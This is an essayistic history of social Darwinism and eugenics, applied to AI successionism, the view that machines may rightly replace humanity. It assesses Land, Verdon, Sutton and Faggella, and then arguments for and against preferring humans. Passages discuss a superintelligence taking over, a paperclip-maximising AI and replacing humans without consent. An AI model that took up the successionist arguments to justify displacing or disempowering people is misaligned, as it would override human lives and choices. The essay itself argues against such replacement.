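Histories of social Darwinism usually begin with Herbert Spencer. In *Social Statics*, published eight years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, he wrote that "all evil results from the non-adaptation of constitution to conditions". *Darwin Unit* (2004), a set of college lecture notes, quotes the passage, in which he compares suffering people to a shrub in poor soil. He thought evil tends to disappear because living things gradually adapt to their conditions, and he opposed state relief for the poor because he thought it interfered with this adaptation. He wrote of people who were not equipped to live that "they die, and it is best they should die", though he approved of private kindness that softened the process.

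Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. Darwin adopted the phrase five years later, persuaded by Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection. But *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) explains that Spencer's own theory was different. Darwin thought selection worked on chance variations, while Spencer thought competition made people exert themselves and improve their skills, and that their children inherited the improvement. In Spencer's theory, competition improves even the losers, whereas in Darwin's they just leave fewer descendants. The biologist August Weismann cast doubt on the inheritance of acquired traits by cutting the tails off mice, whose young still grew tails.

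William Graham Sumner, who taught at Yale, usually appears in this history as Spencer's American deputy. He defended millionaires as a product of natural selection, and in the early 1880s he said that the alternative to the survival of the fittest was the survival of the unfittest. *Social Darwinism* (Bannister, 1988) describes a backlash in which even the *Nation*, a magazine that had sometimes supported him, criticised him, and he almost lost his job in a quarrel with Yale's president over his use of a book by Spencer. By the mid-1880s he had dropped both the epigram and the book. Sumner also attacked rule by the rich and opposed tariffs that protected American manufacturers, so he was not simply defending whoever had succeeded.

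Darwin's cousin Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human heredity by influencing who has children. Many eugenicists wanted governments to intervene because they feared that people they considered unfit were having the most children, though in Darwin's sense this would have made those people the fitter ones. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed compulsory sterilisation, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000.

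Spencer wanted the state to leave people alone, whereas these eugenicists wanted it to decide who could reproduce. Leonard notes in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* that eugenics especially attracted the progressive social scientists who led the movement for labour reform. Calling both Spencer and the eugenicists "social Darwinists" therefore puts opposite policies under one name.

### How critics spread the label

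Few people at the time called any of this social Darwinism. Hodgson (2024), in *Social Darwinism Revisited*, searched JSTOR, a database of academic journals, and found only 126 articles or reviews from 1877 to 1939 that used the term, most of them not in English. In 1880 the French anarchist Émile Gautier used it as the title of a tract against people who cited Darwin to support capitalist competition. Later writers mostly applied it to militarism and to theories of a struggle between races. In his earlier search of English-language journals, Hodgson found only one author who advocated "social Darwinism" by that name, in a 1907 piece on eugenics.

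The American historian Richard Hofstadter made the term "social Darwinism" famous with a 1944 book. Leonard counts 49 English-language articles and reviews in JSTOR that used it from 1916 to 1943, and 4,258 from 1944 to May 2007. JSTOR holds many more articles from the later period, but after adjusting for that, the term still became between seven and eight times as common.

Hofstadter disliked both free markets and biological explanations of society. According to Leonard, he therefore made Spencer and Sumner his main examples and never called progressive reformers social Darwinists, although he recorded that some of them defended eugenics, racism or empire. In *Social Darwinism in American Thought*, Hofstadter concluded that nothing in Darwinism "inevitably made it an apology for competition or force". He thought that the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who emphasised cooperation among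 animals, had interpreted Darwin as logically as Sumner had.

Bannister denies that there was ever a school of social Darwinists. He says a social Darwinist was "something nobody wanted to be", and that defenders of free markets rarely mentioned Darwin. Leonard adds that American businessmen were much more likely to cite religion or the common good. Bannister applies the label only to people who invoked Darwin when they discussed social policy, including through phrases such as "natural selection". A colleague complained that he had defined the issue "so that no one counts".

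Someone can hold an idea without using the usual words for it. Leonard accepts that the rarity of the term "social Darwinism" before 1916 does not prove that the idea was absent. In *Social Darwinism*, O'Connell and Ruse (2021) still use the label for a tradition that goes back to Darwin and Spencer. Hodgson objects to this method because historians who decide in advance what the label means can always find someone who fits it. An accuser can avoid the problem by saying exactly what mistake a person has made.

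### What "fit" means in biology

In biology, an organism's fitness is roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave in particular surroundings, whereas in everyday English a fit person is healthy or well suited to a job. Suppose equal numbers of sighted and blind fish live in a dark cave. Growing eyes uses energy, so each sighted fish leaves an average of 2 surviving young and each blind fish leaves 2.1. The ratio of blind to sighted fish grows by 5 per cent each generation, so after 100 generations it is 1.05^100, or about 130 to 1.

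The blind fish are fitter, but only in the cave. If the roof collapsed and let in light and predators, the sighted fish might become fitter without changing. A tapeworm can also be very fit, but that doesn't make it admirable.

Winning is not reliable evidence of fitness. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, biologists do not conclude that she was less fit than her sister. Similarly, an AI company might win the race to superintelligence because a fire destroyed its rival's data centre.

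Bowler (2009) writes that most late nineteenth-century authors had only the vaguest understanding of Darwin's theory, so they could easily confuse fitness with merit. People who understand the theory well can still be wrong about what follows from it. Hodgson points out that natural selection gives no reason to presume that its results are morally superior. Three philosophical arguments, two of them aimed at the ethics of evolution, help explain why.

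### Hume, Huxley and Moore

The philosopher David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morality often move, without explanation, from describing what is the case to saying what ought to be. Claims about what people ought to do don't follow from purely factual premises. The argument "Machines will outcompete humans, so people should help the machines" therefore needs another premise, perhaps that people should help whatever is going to win. Few people would accept that premise once they saw it written down. In 1940 many Europeans expected Germany to win the war, but this did not give them a duty to help it.

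The American philosopher John Searle challenged Hume's point in 1964. He argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", it follows from this fact that Jones ought to pay. His critics reply that the argument relies on an unstated rule that people should keep their promises. Even if Searle was right, Jones owes the money because he chose to make a promise, and humanity has made no promise to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe.

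Hume's point does not refute an accelerationist who states his values. If he says that the growth of civilisation is good and argues that free markets produce growth, he has supplied the missing premise. His critics then have to show that growth is not always good or that markets do not always produce it.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, called "Darwin's bulldog" for his fierce defence of Darwin, argued in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that evolution cannot guide morality because it produced our cruelty as well as our kindness. A thief, he said, follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He also warned against confusing the fittest with the best. If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

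Huxley called the struggle for existence part of the "cosmic process", and he thought societies make ethical progress by combating this process instead of imitating it. He thought they should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". In an essay he added the next year, he compared civilisation to a garden, where plants that would die in the wild can flourish because someone keeps out frost and weeds.

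Huxley accepted the obvious objection that the gardener is also a product of evolution, but replied that one part of nature can still oppose another. Kropotkin objected that Huxley had portrayed nature as too brutal. Hodgson quotes Kropotkin's view that natural selection keeps finding ways of "avoiding competition as much as possible". Kropotkin was right that animals often help each other. But ants cooperate within a nest and also fight wars against other nests, so people who look to ants for guidance still have to decide which behaviour to copy.

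Land would say that no garden lasts. Huxley agreed that the cosmic process would win in the end, but still thought people should resist it for as long as they could.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Spencer for moving too easily from "more evolved" to "better". If "good" simply meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved society is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask that question, so the two expressions do not mean the same thing. By the same test, "good" does not mean "more intelligent" or "uses more energy" either.

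The test has a well-known weakness. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might similarly turn out to be intelligence, even though the words have different meanings. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and anyone who equates goodness with intelligence needs a comparable argument.

Moore also noticed that Spencer sometimes judged evolution by a different standard, calling it good because it brings more pleasure than pain. This position is more sensible, but it requires judging each result of evolution by the pleasure and pain it brings. An evolved machine that felt nothing would have no value by this standard, unless it improved someone else's life.

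### Treating victory as proof of worth

People who accuse accelerationists of social Darwinism may mean any of three things:

1. Accelerationists infer that something is worthy because it has won or is going to win.
2. They rank beings and conclude that others may sacrifice the lower ones.
3. They present a political choice as a law of nature.

Someone can make one of these mistakes without making the others. Nietzsche, for example, denied that the winners of the struggle for life are superior, but he still ranked people and thought the lower ones expendable.

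Hofstadter opened his conclusion with the philosopher William James's objection to judging worth by victory. James mocked the "deification of survival", which finds nothing excellent in a survivor "except the capacity for more survival still". The critique of Land in Triple Ampersand accuses him of this mistake, saying that in his philosophy "whatever survives is taken to deserve survival". It adds that competition never takes place in a neutral arena, because people can design the conditions and argue about them. For example, the cheapest builder wins if a town lets builders compete on price alone, but a different builder may win if the town also enforces a fire code. Neither result shows which builder deserved to win.

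Land states his position most directly in "Hell-Baked", a post on his blog *Xenosystems*. He accepts the label of social Darwinism, which he defines as "the proposition that Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". He infers that everything of value "has been built in Hell", since human abilities, including intelligence, came out of "a vast butcher's yard of unbounded carnage". He also writes that "Malthusian relaxation is the whole of mercy", referring to Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that populations tend to grow until they run short of food. Land means that people can be merciful only while there is enough for everyone, and he thinks such periods let human abilities decay.

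In *Book review*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2024) accepts that human intelligence came from a process that killed enormous numbers of creatures. But she thinks the word "Hell" exaggerates, because it suggests a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is an equal loss for the other. Chess is zero-sum because people designed it that way. Nature is harsh, but its contests are rarely zero-sum. For example, a bee gets food from a flower and pollinates it.

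A better example may be mitochondria, which release energy in our cells. They descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago, and both partners have probably left far more descendants than they would have apart. Every human brain depends on this partnership. Selection built the partnership too, as Land could answer, because cells with mitochondria still had to outcompete other cells. But this also means that a society can get valuable things by rewarding cooperation, without making life more hellish.

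Taylor also mentions future "singletons" as a difficulty for Land's definition. A singleton is a single agent, such as a world government or a superintelligence, powerful enough to prevent serious competition. If one existed, Darwinian processes would have a limit after all.

Even if everything valuable came from carnage, that would not justify more of it. Surgeons learned a great deal from treating wounded soldiers, but nobody should start a war to improve surgery. The carnage also produced tapeworms and smallpox, so Land needs some other standard to identify what is valuable.

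He has one, intelligence, and this is his best defence. He can say that he values intelligence for itself and favours competition because nothing else has ever produced it. His other posts support this reading, because he often despises the winners. In "The Monkey Trap" he argues that humans had hands useful enough to build a technological civilisation while still fairly stupid, and that they then used it to pursue happiness instead of becoming cleverer. He also thinks left-wing politics has been winning for a long time, and regards this as decline.

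But if competition can favor stupidity for centuries, Land has little reason to expect it to produce a machine he would admire. He might reply that stupidity wins only temporarily and that the most intelligent competitor will win in the end. Nobody can observe the end, though, so this reply does not help people decide which machines to build now.

### Ranking beings by their worth

The best-known accusation that AI developers have inherited the eugenicists' ranking of people comes from Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute. In their paper "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind much of the effort to build human-level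 general AI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that racism, ableism and other prejudices that drove the eugenicists are still widespread in that effort. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead, because people can develop safety procedures for those.

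Transhumanism has real historical connections to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a movement's origins do not show what its members believe now. Many of the American economists who campaigned for labour laws a century ago also supported eugenics, and this does not discredit every labour law.

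Ozy Brennan replied in *Asterisk* that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes had already objected in 2023, when Gebru and Torres were first using the term, that it resembled a conspiracy theory and neglected the long tradition of left-wing futurism. These objections are fair to the extent that the seven movements include both people who want humans to keep control of AI and people who would welcome a successor. Accelerationism is not one of the seven. Critics therefore need evidence of what each person believes, which the acronym does not provide.

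Gebru and Torres are more persuasive about the reasoning than about the history. Eugenicists thought that some people were worth more than others, largely because of their intelligence, and that this entitled officials to decide what happened to the rest. Someone who thinks a more intelligent machine is entitled to dispose of less intelligent humans reasons similarly, even if they know nothing about eugenics.

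There is good evidence that Land ranks people like this. *Invaders from the Future*, a book chapter about his politics and use of science fiction, describes a post called "Revenge of the Nerds", in which he divides humanity into nerds and "obsolescing" masses. He says the masses need the nerds' skills, but the nerds are automating the masses' work and will not need them. *Prospect* reports that Land loathed the language of human rights and tried to debunk the idea of a common humanity. Without that idea, he has little reason to object to sacrificing the masses once they are no longer useful.

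Land's defenders can point out that he rejects white nationalism. According to Taylor, he doubts that there is a single white race and dislikes the movement's populism, though he takes claims about inherited differences between human groups seriously. He therefore does not want one race to rule, but that does not protect people he considers stupid.

Ranking lives by their value is not always wrong. A doctor might privately think that a brilliant young scientist has a more valuable life ahead of her than an elderly patient does, but the doctor would still be a murderer if she killed the patient to give the scientist his heart. The charge of social Darwinism is serious when someone moves from thinking that one being is worth more than another to thinking that we may sacrifice the other. Shiller thinks that artificial people would have better lives than ours, but he rules out force and so does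 not take this step.

### Presenting a choice as a law of nature

Bannister gives a legal example. In 1872 an English court convicted several gas workers of conspiracy after a strike, and liberal critics said the law obviously served one class. Holmes, then a young lawyer, replied that every law favours one group over others in the "struggle for life", and that legislation must lead in the long run to "the survival of the fittest". His reply made the law sound like part of nature, but Parliament had made it, and in 1875 Parliament changed it so that ordinary strikes no longer counted as criminal conspiracies.

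Reformers made the same mistake. Bannister describes how the journalist Ray Stannard Baker took racial violence as proof that the United States needed segregation laws to keep order, even though his own notebooks contained evidence that the laws were causing the violence. Baker had mistaken the result of a political decision for a natural condition that the decision was supposed to control.

Verdon and bayeslord similarly describe the growth of technology as the "will of the universe". This description turns attention away from the decisions of investors, who choose to pay for data centres, and governments, which choose whether to let companies build them. Sutton's statement that succession is inevitable has the same effect, although he does not deny that people make these decisions.

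The critique in Triple Ampersand compares Land's claim of inevitability to a card that excuses its holder from replying to anyone, "stamped with 'what is coming'". If Land treats objections as symptoms of human panic, he never has to consider whether any of them is correct. His best answer, which is right, is that a forecast can be true even if people find it convenient. Critics therefore cannot refute a forecast by objecting to how people use it, though even a true forecast would not excuse recklessness.

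### How the charges apply to four thinkers

| | Treats victory as proof of worth | Ranks beings so that others may sacrifice the lower | Presents a choice as a law of nature | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Land | Partly; he values intelligence but trusts competition to produce it | Yes; he ranks intelligence above humanity and rejects human rights | Yes; he says politics cannot restrain capital for long | He is making a forecast, and he values intelligence rather than victory |
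| Guillaume Verdon | Largely; he infers what people should do from what physics favours | Partly; he would let non-biological minds succeed us, but does not call for harming anyone | Yes; he appeals to the "will of the universe" | Growth is good in itself, and people can help or hinder it |
| Richard Sutton | Partly; he expects the most intelligent to gain power, but has a separate reason to admire designed minds | Partly; he places designed minds at a later stage than humans, but wants change to be voluntary | Yes; he calls succession inevitable | People should still try to make the future good |
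| Daniel Faggella | No; an AI has to be worthy before it takes over | Yes, if the successor is worthy | Mostly no; he wants people to decide what kind of successor to create | Humanity should hand over the future willingly, and only to a conscious, growing mind |

Verdon's mistake is closer to Spencer's than to Land's. He and bayeslord trust competition to favour conscious machines, which assumes that good things win rather than that winning makes them good. Even so, the assumption gives people the same excuse for doing nothing that Spencer gave governments.

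Sutton has a better defence against the charge of equating victory with merit, because by his standard a ruthless machine that nobody understood would not become admirable just by winning. But he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" without specifying which machine would have to win, so he was trusting the winner to be good.

Faggella avoids the victory charge because he asks whether a successor is worthy before it has any power. But this exposes him more to the ranking charge, since someone has to judge which minds are worth more. The eugenicists also promised to judge worth scientifically. Virginia's officials classified Carrie Buck, the young woman in the 1927 sterilisation case, as "feeble-minded", but historians later found school records showing that she had been an ordinary pupil. Judging a machine's inner life would be much harder. Faggella can reply that humanity should give up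 the future willingly, which would protect people from a mistaken judgement as long as each of them could refuse. If a majority or a single company could consent for everyone, objectors would have no more protection than Buck had.

None of this shows that humans are worth more than every possible machine, or that preferring humans is more than a prejudice. The ranking charge assumes only that a being should not lose its life or its say in the future because it ranks lower.

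### Whether the label helps

"Social Darwinist" is a fair description of Land, who accepts the label and applies natural selection to society. He would meet even Bannister's strict definition, as would Verdon and bayeslord, who treat evolution as a model for economic policy and cite Fisher's theorem about natural selection. The label fits Sutton less well, because his reasons for welcoming AI do not depend on natural selection, and it hardly fits Faggella at all.

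The label can also mislead people about who is making a mistake. In 1932 the sociologist Talcott Parsons used "social Darwinism" for any application of variation and selection to the evolution of society. By that definition Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich are all social Darwinists, even though Hendrycks describes selection among AIs because he wants people to stop it. Hodgson suspects that fear of the label has put many social scientists off using Darwin's ideas. If AI researchers became equally nervous, they would lose a useful way to work out which kinds of AI will do best under competition.

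The label also has unwanted associations. Hodgson complains that writers have applied it to both Hitler and Spencer, who opposed war and empire. A reader who sees it applied to Sutton may assume he is a racist and ignore his argument, or may find that his argument is not about race and dismiss the criticism as a smear.

The American sociologist Lester Ward was a leading opponent of laissez-faire, the doctrine that governments should leave markets alone. But Leonard quotes him as saying in 1907 that it was "wholly inappropriate" to call the doctrine social Darwinism, because he had never seen its supporters appeal to a distinctively Darwinian principle. Ward said the fallacy lay elsewhere. Critics of successionism can likewise make their case without mentioning Darwin, by asking Verdon why people should do what the universe favours and asking Faggella who may refuse a worthy successor.

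## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

People who object to ranking minds by worth may seem to do so themselves if they put humans ahead of every machine. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of this at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) described the quarrel in *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article for which they spoke to two guests. Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

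Accounts of the quarrel differ. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013, according to *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023). In April 2026, Musk testified in court that OpenAI exists because of the insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived (quoted in The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*).

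Musk had an interest in telling this story, because he was suing OpenAI and it helped him to show that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. The jury rejected his lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the verdict is not evidence of what Page said. The merger that Page predicts in the *Times* article is much milder than extinction. But other people do think that humanity's extinction would be acceptable, so the accusation needs an answer whoever made it.

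Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term in the 1970s, arguing that someone who ignores a pig's pain because it is a pig makes the same kind of mistake as a racist. Successionists apply this argument to the preference for humans over machines.

### The argument from capacities

The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) imagines a technology that gives chimpanzees the same capacity for autonomy and practical reasoning as adult humans. If people have rights because of these capacities, the chimpanzees would have the same rights, even though they would still be chimpanzees. A successionist can argue in the same way about machines:

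1. A being's moral worth depends on its capacities, such as being conscious, suffering and making plans.
2. Its species and physical material matter only if they affect those capacities.
3. A machine with our capacities would therefore matter as much as we do.
4. A machine with greater capacities might matter more.
5. A future full of such machines could therefore be better than a human one.

According to Vox, Faggella told the audience at his symposium not to tie morality for ever to "23 chromosomes", and he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best one to carry it.

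The first three steps are hard to reject. If you discovered that an old friend had a computer in her skull instead of a brain, and that she had really felt everything she said she felt, you would not conclude that hurting her had been harmless.

Step 4 is weaker, because greater capacities may give a being different needs without giving it a higher status. The National Humanities Center says that a being's moral status rises only when others owe it a new type of consideration. Someone with unusually sensitive skin needs softer clothes, but this doesn't make her more important than other people. Most people also don't think that a brilliant woman has a stronger right to life than her less brilliant brother.

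A being's capacities may affect its moral protection only up to a threshold. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that if we may eat animals because we are smarter than they are, then much smarter aliens may eat us. The English philosopher Bernard Williams replied that a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, rather than how much less it understands than we do. If so, people above the threshold keep their protection when something smarter arrives.

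If step 4 is true, ordinary humans could be in danger. Douglas (2013) discusses the worry that beings with a higher moral status would reduce our "immunity to permissible harm". Most people think we may sacrifice a mouse to save a person, so perhaps it would be permissible to sacrifice a person to save one of these beings. Douglas thinks this could happen without making the overall distribution of immunity worse, presumably because the new beings could gain the immunity that humans lost. But the prospect of losing immunity gives people a good reason not to create such beings. Shiller thinks we should create better lives if we lose comparatively little by doing so, but we would lose a great deal if it became permissible to sacrifice us.

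### Williams on the human point of view

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues that people can put humans first without proving that humans have special capacities or believing that they are important to the universe. People need only believe that humans are "more important to us". He thinks that the universe has no point of view, so humanity can be neither important nor unimportant to it. This counts against successionists who dismiss humanity as too small or too brief to matter, and against Sutton's advice to take the universe's point of view.

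Williams gives the example of a burning building. Rescuers who hear that human beings are trapped inside do not first ask how intelligent or self-aware each of them is. Singer replaces "human being" with a list of properties, such as rationality and self-awareness, and checks whether each individual has them. By this standard, a newborn baby or someone with severe dementia may not count as a person.

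Williams asks why these properties should matter if being human does not. If they matter because people value them, people value being human too. Saying that it is simply better for the world to contain rational creatures relies on a cosmic standard again. Insects have diversified in ways as astonishing as anything humans have done, and Williams sees no neutral standard by which our talents are better than theirs.

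Singer's own answer is that suffering matters, whoever feels it. Some utilitarians explain this by imagining an ideal observer who is aware of all suffering and cares about it equally. Williams replies that if any of us really took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, we would find it an unendurable nightmare and want to annihilate the planet. This is a good reason not to model ourselves on such an observer, but a successionist can still say, without relying on the observer, that pain is bad for whoever feels it, including a machine.

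Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against a similar objection from the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who points out that people can value rationality without believing in any cosmic order. Grau thinks Williams would have no real argument with such people, except to say that their values have no firmer foundation than a concern for humanity has. This seems right, and it means that successionists cannot claim to be neutral, because they also chose their standards, consciousness and intelligence, from a human point of view, though it does not show that they chose badly.

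Williams also imagines benevolent aliens arriving who are much better than us at running peaceful societies. They find that our cultural differences cause trouble and offer to remove those differences painlessly. Later they might decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who regard loyalty to their species as a prejudice would find it difficult to refuse, because their reluctance might be just another prejudice. Williams thinks that people may resist out of loyalty to humanity, and he ends by asking, "Which side are you on?"

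He accepts that intelligent aliens would change the question. Animals cannot ask us to justify ourselves, so we only have to decide how to treat them. Someone who thought that was all we had to decide about aliens would have "seriously underestimated the problem". A conscious machine that could argue for its own interests would be in the aliens' position, and "we are human and you are not" might not satisfy it.

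### Value to someone

Sigal Samuel, the journalist who wrote about successionists for Vox, asks who a superior species would be more valuable to. Value, she writes, is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". If she is right, showing that machines would score higher on some measure of complexity or intelligence does not by itself establish that humans should make way for them.

Samuel's argument is a strong reply to anyone who would be content with a universe full of unconscious machines, because nothing those machines built would be valuable to anyone. But it does not show that only humans count, since a conscious machine would be someone, and its life could be valuable to it.

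The successionist can then add up the value of each life to whoever lives it, as Shiller's argument allows. Samuel could answer that the total is not valuable to anybody, since no one lives all those lives, and that machines nobody has built yet lose nothing if they never exist. This answer is reasonable, but it can't be the whole truth about future generations. As Shiller's example of climate change suggests, we must sometimes care about lives that are not yet valuable to anyone.

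### Loyalty to one's own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She would not agree to kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She thinks successionists are wrong to deny this preference altogether.

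The comparison with a family shows that loving someone partly means not treating her as replaceable, which the argument from capacities leaves out. If a neighbour offered to exchange your daughter for a cleverer child, you would refuse, whether or not the other child really was cleverer.

Panickssery says biology has hardwired this preference into her, but being hardwired does not justify it. One of her readers replied that he has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. To defend her preference, she needs to say that people can endorse preferring their own kind after thinking about it. Many people do endorse it, and unlike the desire to hurt opponents, it does not have to make anyone's life worse.

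A more serious difficulty is that people love their relatives largely because they have shared their lives with them, which they have not done with most of humanity. Someone might know an AI companion better than almost any human and feel more loyal to it. Panickssery's argument allows that person to care more about the companion than about strangers, as long as they do not decide for everyone else that it should replace humanity.

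### The comparison with racism

A racist could adapt all of these replies, saying that white people are more important to him, that value is always value to someone, and that his race is like an extended family. Successionists therefore ask why favoring one's species is more acceptable than favoring one's race.

Williams answers that racists have seldom treated race as a sufficient reason. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims were false and self-serving. By contrast, "it's a human being" works as a reason without such support. Savulescu objects that racists could use race in the same way. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admitted the difference did not prove his case. But Savulescu is right about what matters most here, because a racist who gave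 up his false claims and simply preferred white people would still wrong the people he excluded.

A better way to distinguish the cases is by what the preference does to others. A father may spend his savings on his own child, but he may not rob another child to provide for his own. Racists have enslaved people, driven them from their homes and denied them the vote. People who decide not to build a successor take nothing from anyone, because the successor does not exist. The comparison with racism would be much closer if conscious machines already existed and their owners deleted them whenever it was convenient.

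It also matters who has the power. Williams notices that people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and sympathise with it in subordinate ones. Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, asks whether it would be racist for a Native American to want English colonists not to wipe out his people, and thinks this would be a very strange use of the word. Humans facing a hostile superintelligence would be like the Native Americans, whereas humans who own a conscious machine today would be more like the colonists. Loyalty to humanity can justify self-defence against the superintelligence without justifying cruelty to the machine.

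The hardest case is a white separatist who says he only wants his race to continue, not to rule anyone. But people of different races can marry, raise children and share a language and a culture, so the separatist has to exclude people who could join his community. Williams points out that humans and aliens could not mix in this way. The difference between humans and machines may be just as deep. If machines came to live among us as friends and colleagues, though, the separatist's position and the humanist's would look more alike, and humanists would have to accept the machines into their community.

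### Whether everyone may defend their own

A 2026 exchange on LessWrong gives an example of relying on loyalty alone. The writer who began it described a "forest successionist" who asks what you like about forests, then offers you plastic plants with more of every quality you list. He thought people could lose what matters about love or happiness in the same way, because nobody can define these things completely. He proposed a kind of territoriality, in which people may defend their part of the universe and pursue their own goals without proving those goals are objectively best.

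One reader replied that a better forest does not have to be plastic. He would be delighted by a forest with more wildlife, no mosquitoes and enormous trees, and loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on America's West Coast. Similarly, some successors would be worse than us, but that doesn't show that all of them would be.

The same reader then argued that territoriality is self-defeating. If having a goal is enough to justify pursuing it, then employees of AI laboratories who want to build superintelligence are justified in doing so, and the AI is justified in pursuing its own goal of taking over the universe. If opponents of successionism instead say what makes a future valuable, they have to admit that a future without humans might contain more of it.

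Opponents can accept the second option without accepting replacement. They can admit that some non-human future might be better than ours and still insist that nobody may bring it about by taking away people's lives or choices. In the same way, a man can admit that a hospital would do more good on his land than his house does and still deny that anyone may demolish the house while he is asleep inside. This also limits what territoriality can justify, because a laboratory's employees are not defending their own territory when they endanger everyone else's.

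### What a successor might lack

People can also prefer humans because they doubt that machines would have what makes human life valuable. Alexander imagines two futures. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we could not understand and remember us fondly. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys everything else. He thinks the default outcome lies in between, so it matters which traits a successor would have.

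The first trait is consciousness. Alexander thinks its permanent disappearance might be a total loss. With luck, consciousness is a basic feature of processing information, and anything clever enough to replace us will have it. But perhaps only a few kinds of useful information processing are conscious, and machines may not need them.

He would also be more willing to accept a successor made up of distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a language model can already run at once, but when they work together they might resemble a single hive mind more than a nation. This could matter even if the hive mind were conscious, because it could not have friendships, and nobody within it could disagree with the rest and turn out to be right.

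Alexander's third concern is art, science, philosophy and curiosity. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would study physics because it would help with that goal, but would have no such reason to compose music. Alexander suspects that human music is a by-product of other features of the brain, and that much art comes from people's desire to impress each other. An AI built for a single purpose might lack both those features and that desire.

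Page expected humans to merge with AI, which could preserve these traits, but Alexander thinks this will not happen by default. He notes that surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but people prefer to hold them. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but the human no longer adds anything. A person who merged with an AI might likewise make the AI worse, and competition would then favour AIs that stayed separate.

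A successionist could object that wanting individuals and music is a human prejudice. But Faggella also has to decide which traits make a successor worthy, so he can't reject Alexander's list merely because a human wrote it. Alexander concludes that an AI he would accept will not appear by default, and that people should do the work needed to make one before they consider giving up the future.

### Replacement without consent

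Alexander admits he would still feel some resistance if a successor had every trait on his list. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far better than ours. He thinks we should stop them if we could do it with a microbe or a computer virus, and he bets that even Page would agree.

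His reason is that the aliens would violate our rights to life, liberty and property. Aliens have these rights too, so he does not have to claim that humans matter more. If humans attacked a peaceful alien planet, the aliens would have the same right to defend themselves. This is the best reply to successionists, because it works even if they are right about the value of machines.

A successionist might answer that rights are not absolute, and that a wonderful enough future could outweigh them. Most people accept that a government may take someone's land to build a railway if it pays for the land. But people who are killed cannot be compensated. They also gain nothing from the wonderful future, so they have been used for the benefit of others who do not yet exist.

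Agreement would not always count as consent. An AI company could make people so dependent on its machines that they no longer wanted to refuse, as a drug dealer can with an addict. Others might agree because someone had falsely told them that the machines were conscious. To consent, people would need accurate information and a real chance to say no. Even then, each person could give up only their own place in the future, so a majority that voted for extinction could not consent for the rest.

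### Having different descendants

Rights protect people who exist, but they do not guarantee that there will be humans in the distant future. Suppose a generation has eight billion people and every couple freely decides to have one child. Each generation would be half as large as the one before it. After 33 generations, or about a thousand years, no humans would be left, even though no one had killed anybody or stopped anyone from having children.

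People who rely only on rights could not object to letting the population fall. Williams and Panickssery could, because loyalty to humanity gives people a reason to want it to continue and to try to persuade others to have children. But they could not call letting the population fall murder, and forcing people to have children would be a greater wrong.

The choices would have to stay free. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans may die out because sex robots were more fun than real relationships. It is doubtful that people choose freely when a company has designed the alternative to be irresistible. A reader of Panickssery's post raised the opposite danger, that most people might come to regard having an unenhanced child as abuse and forbid it.

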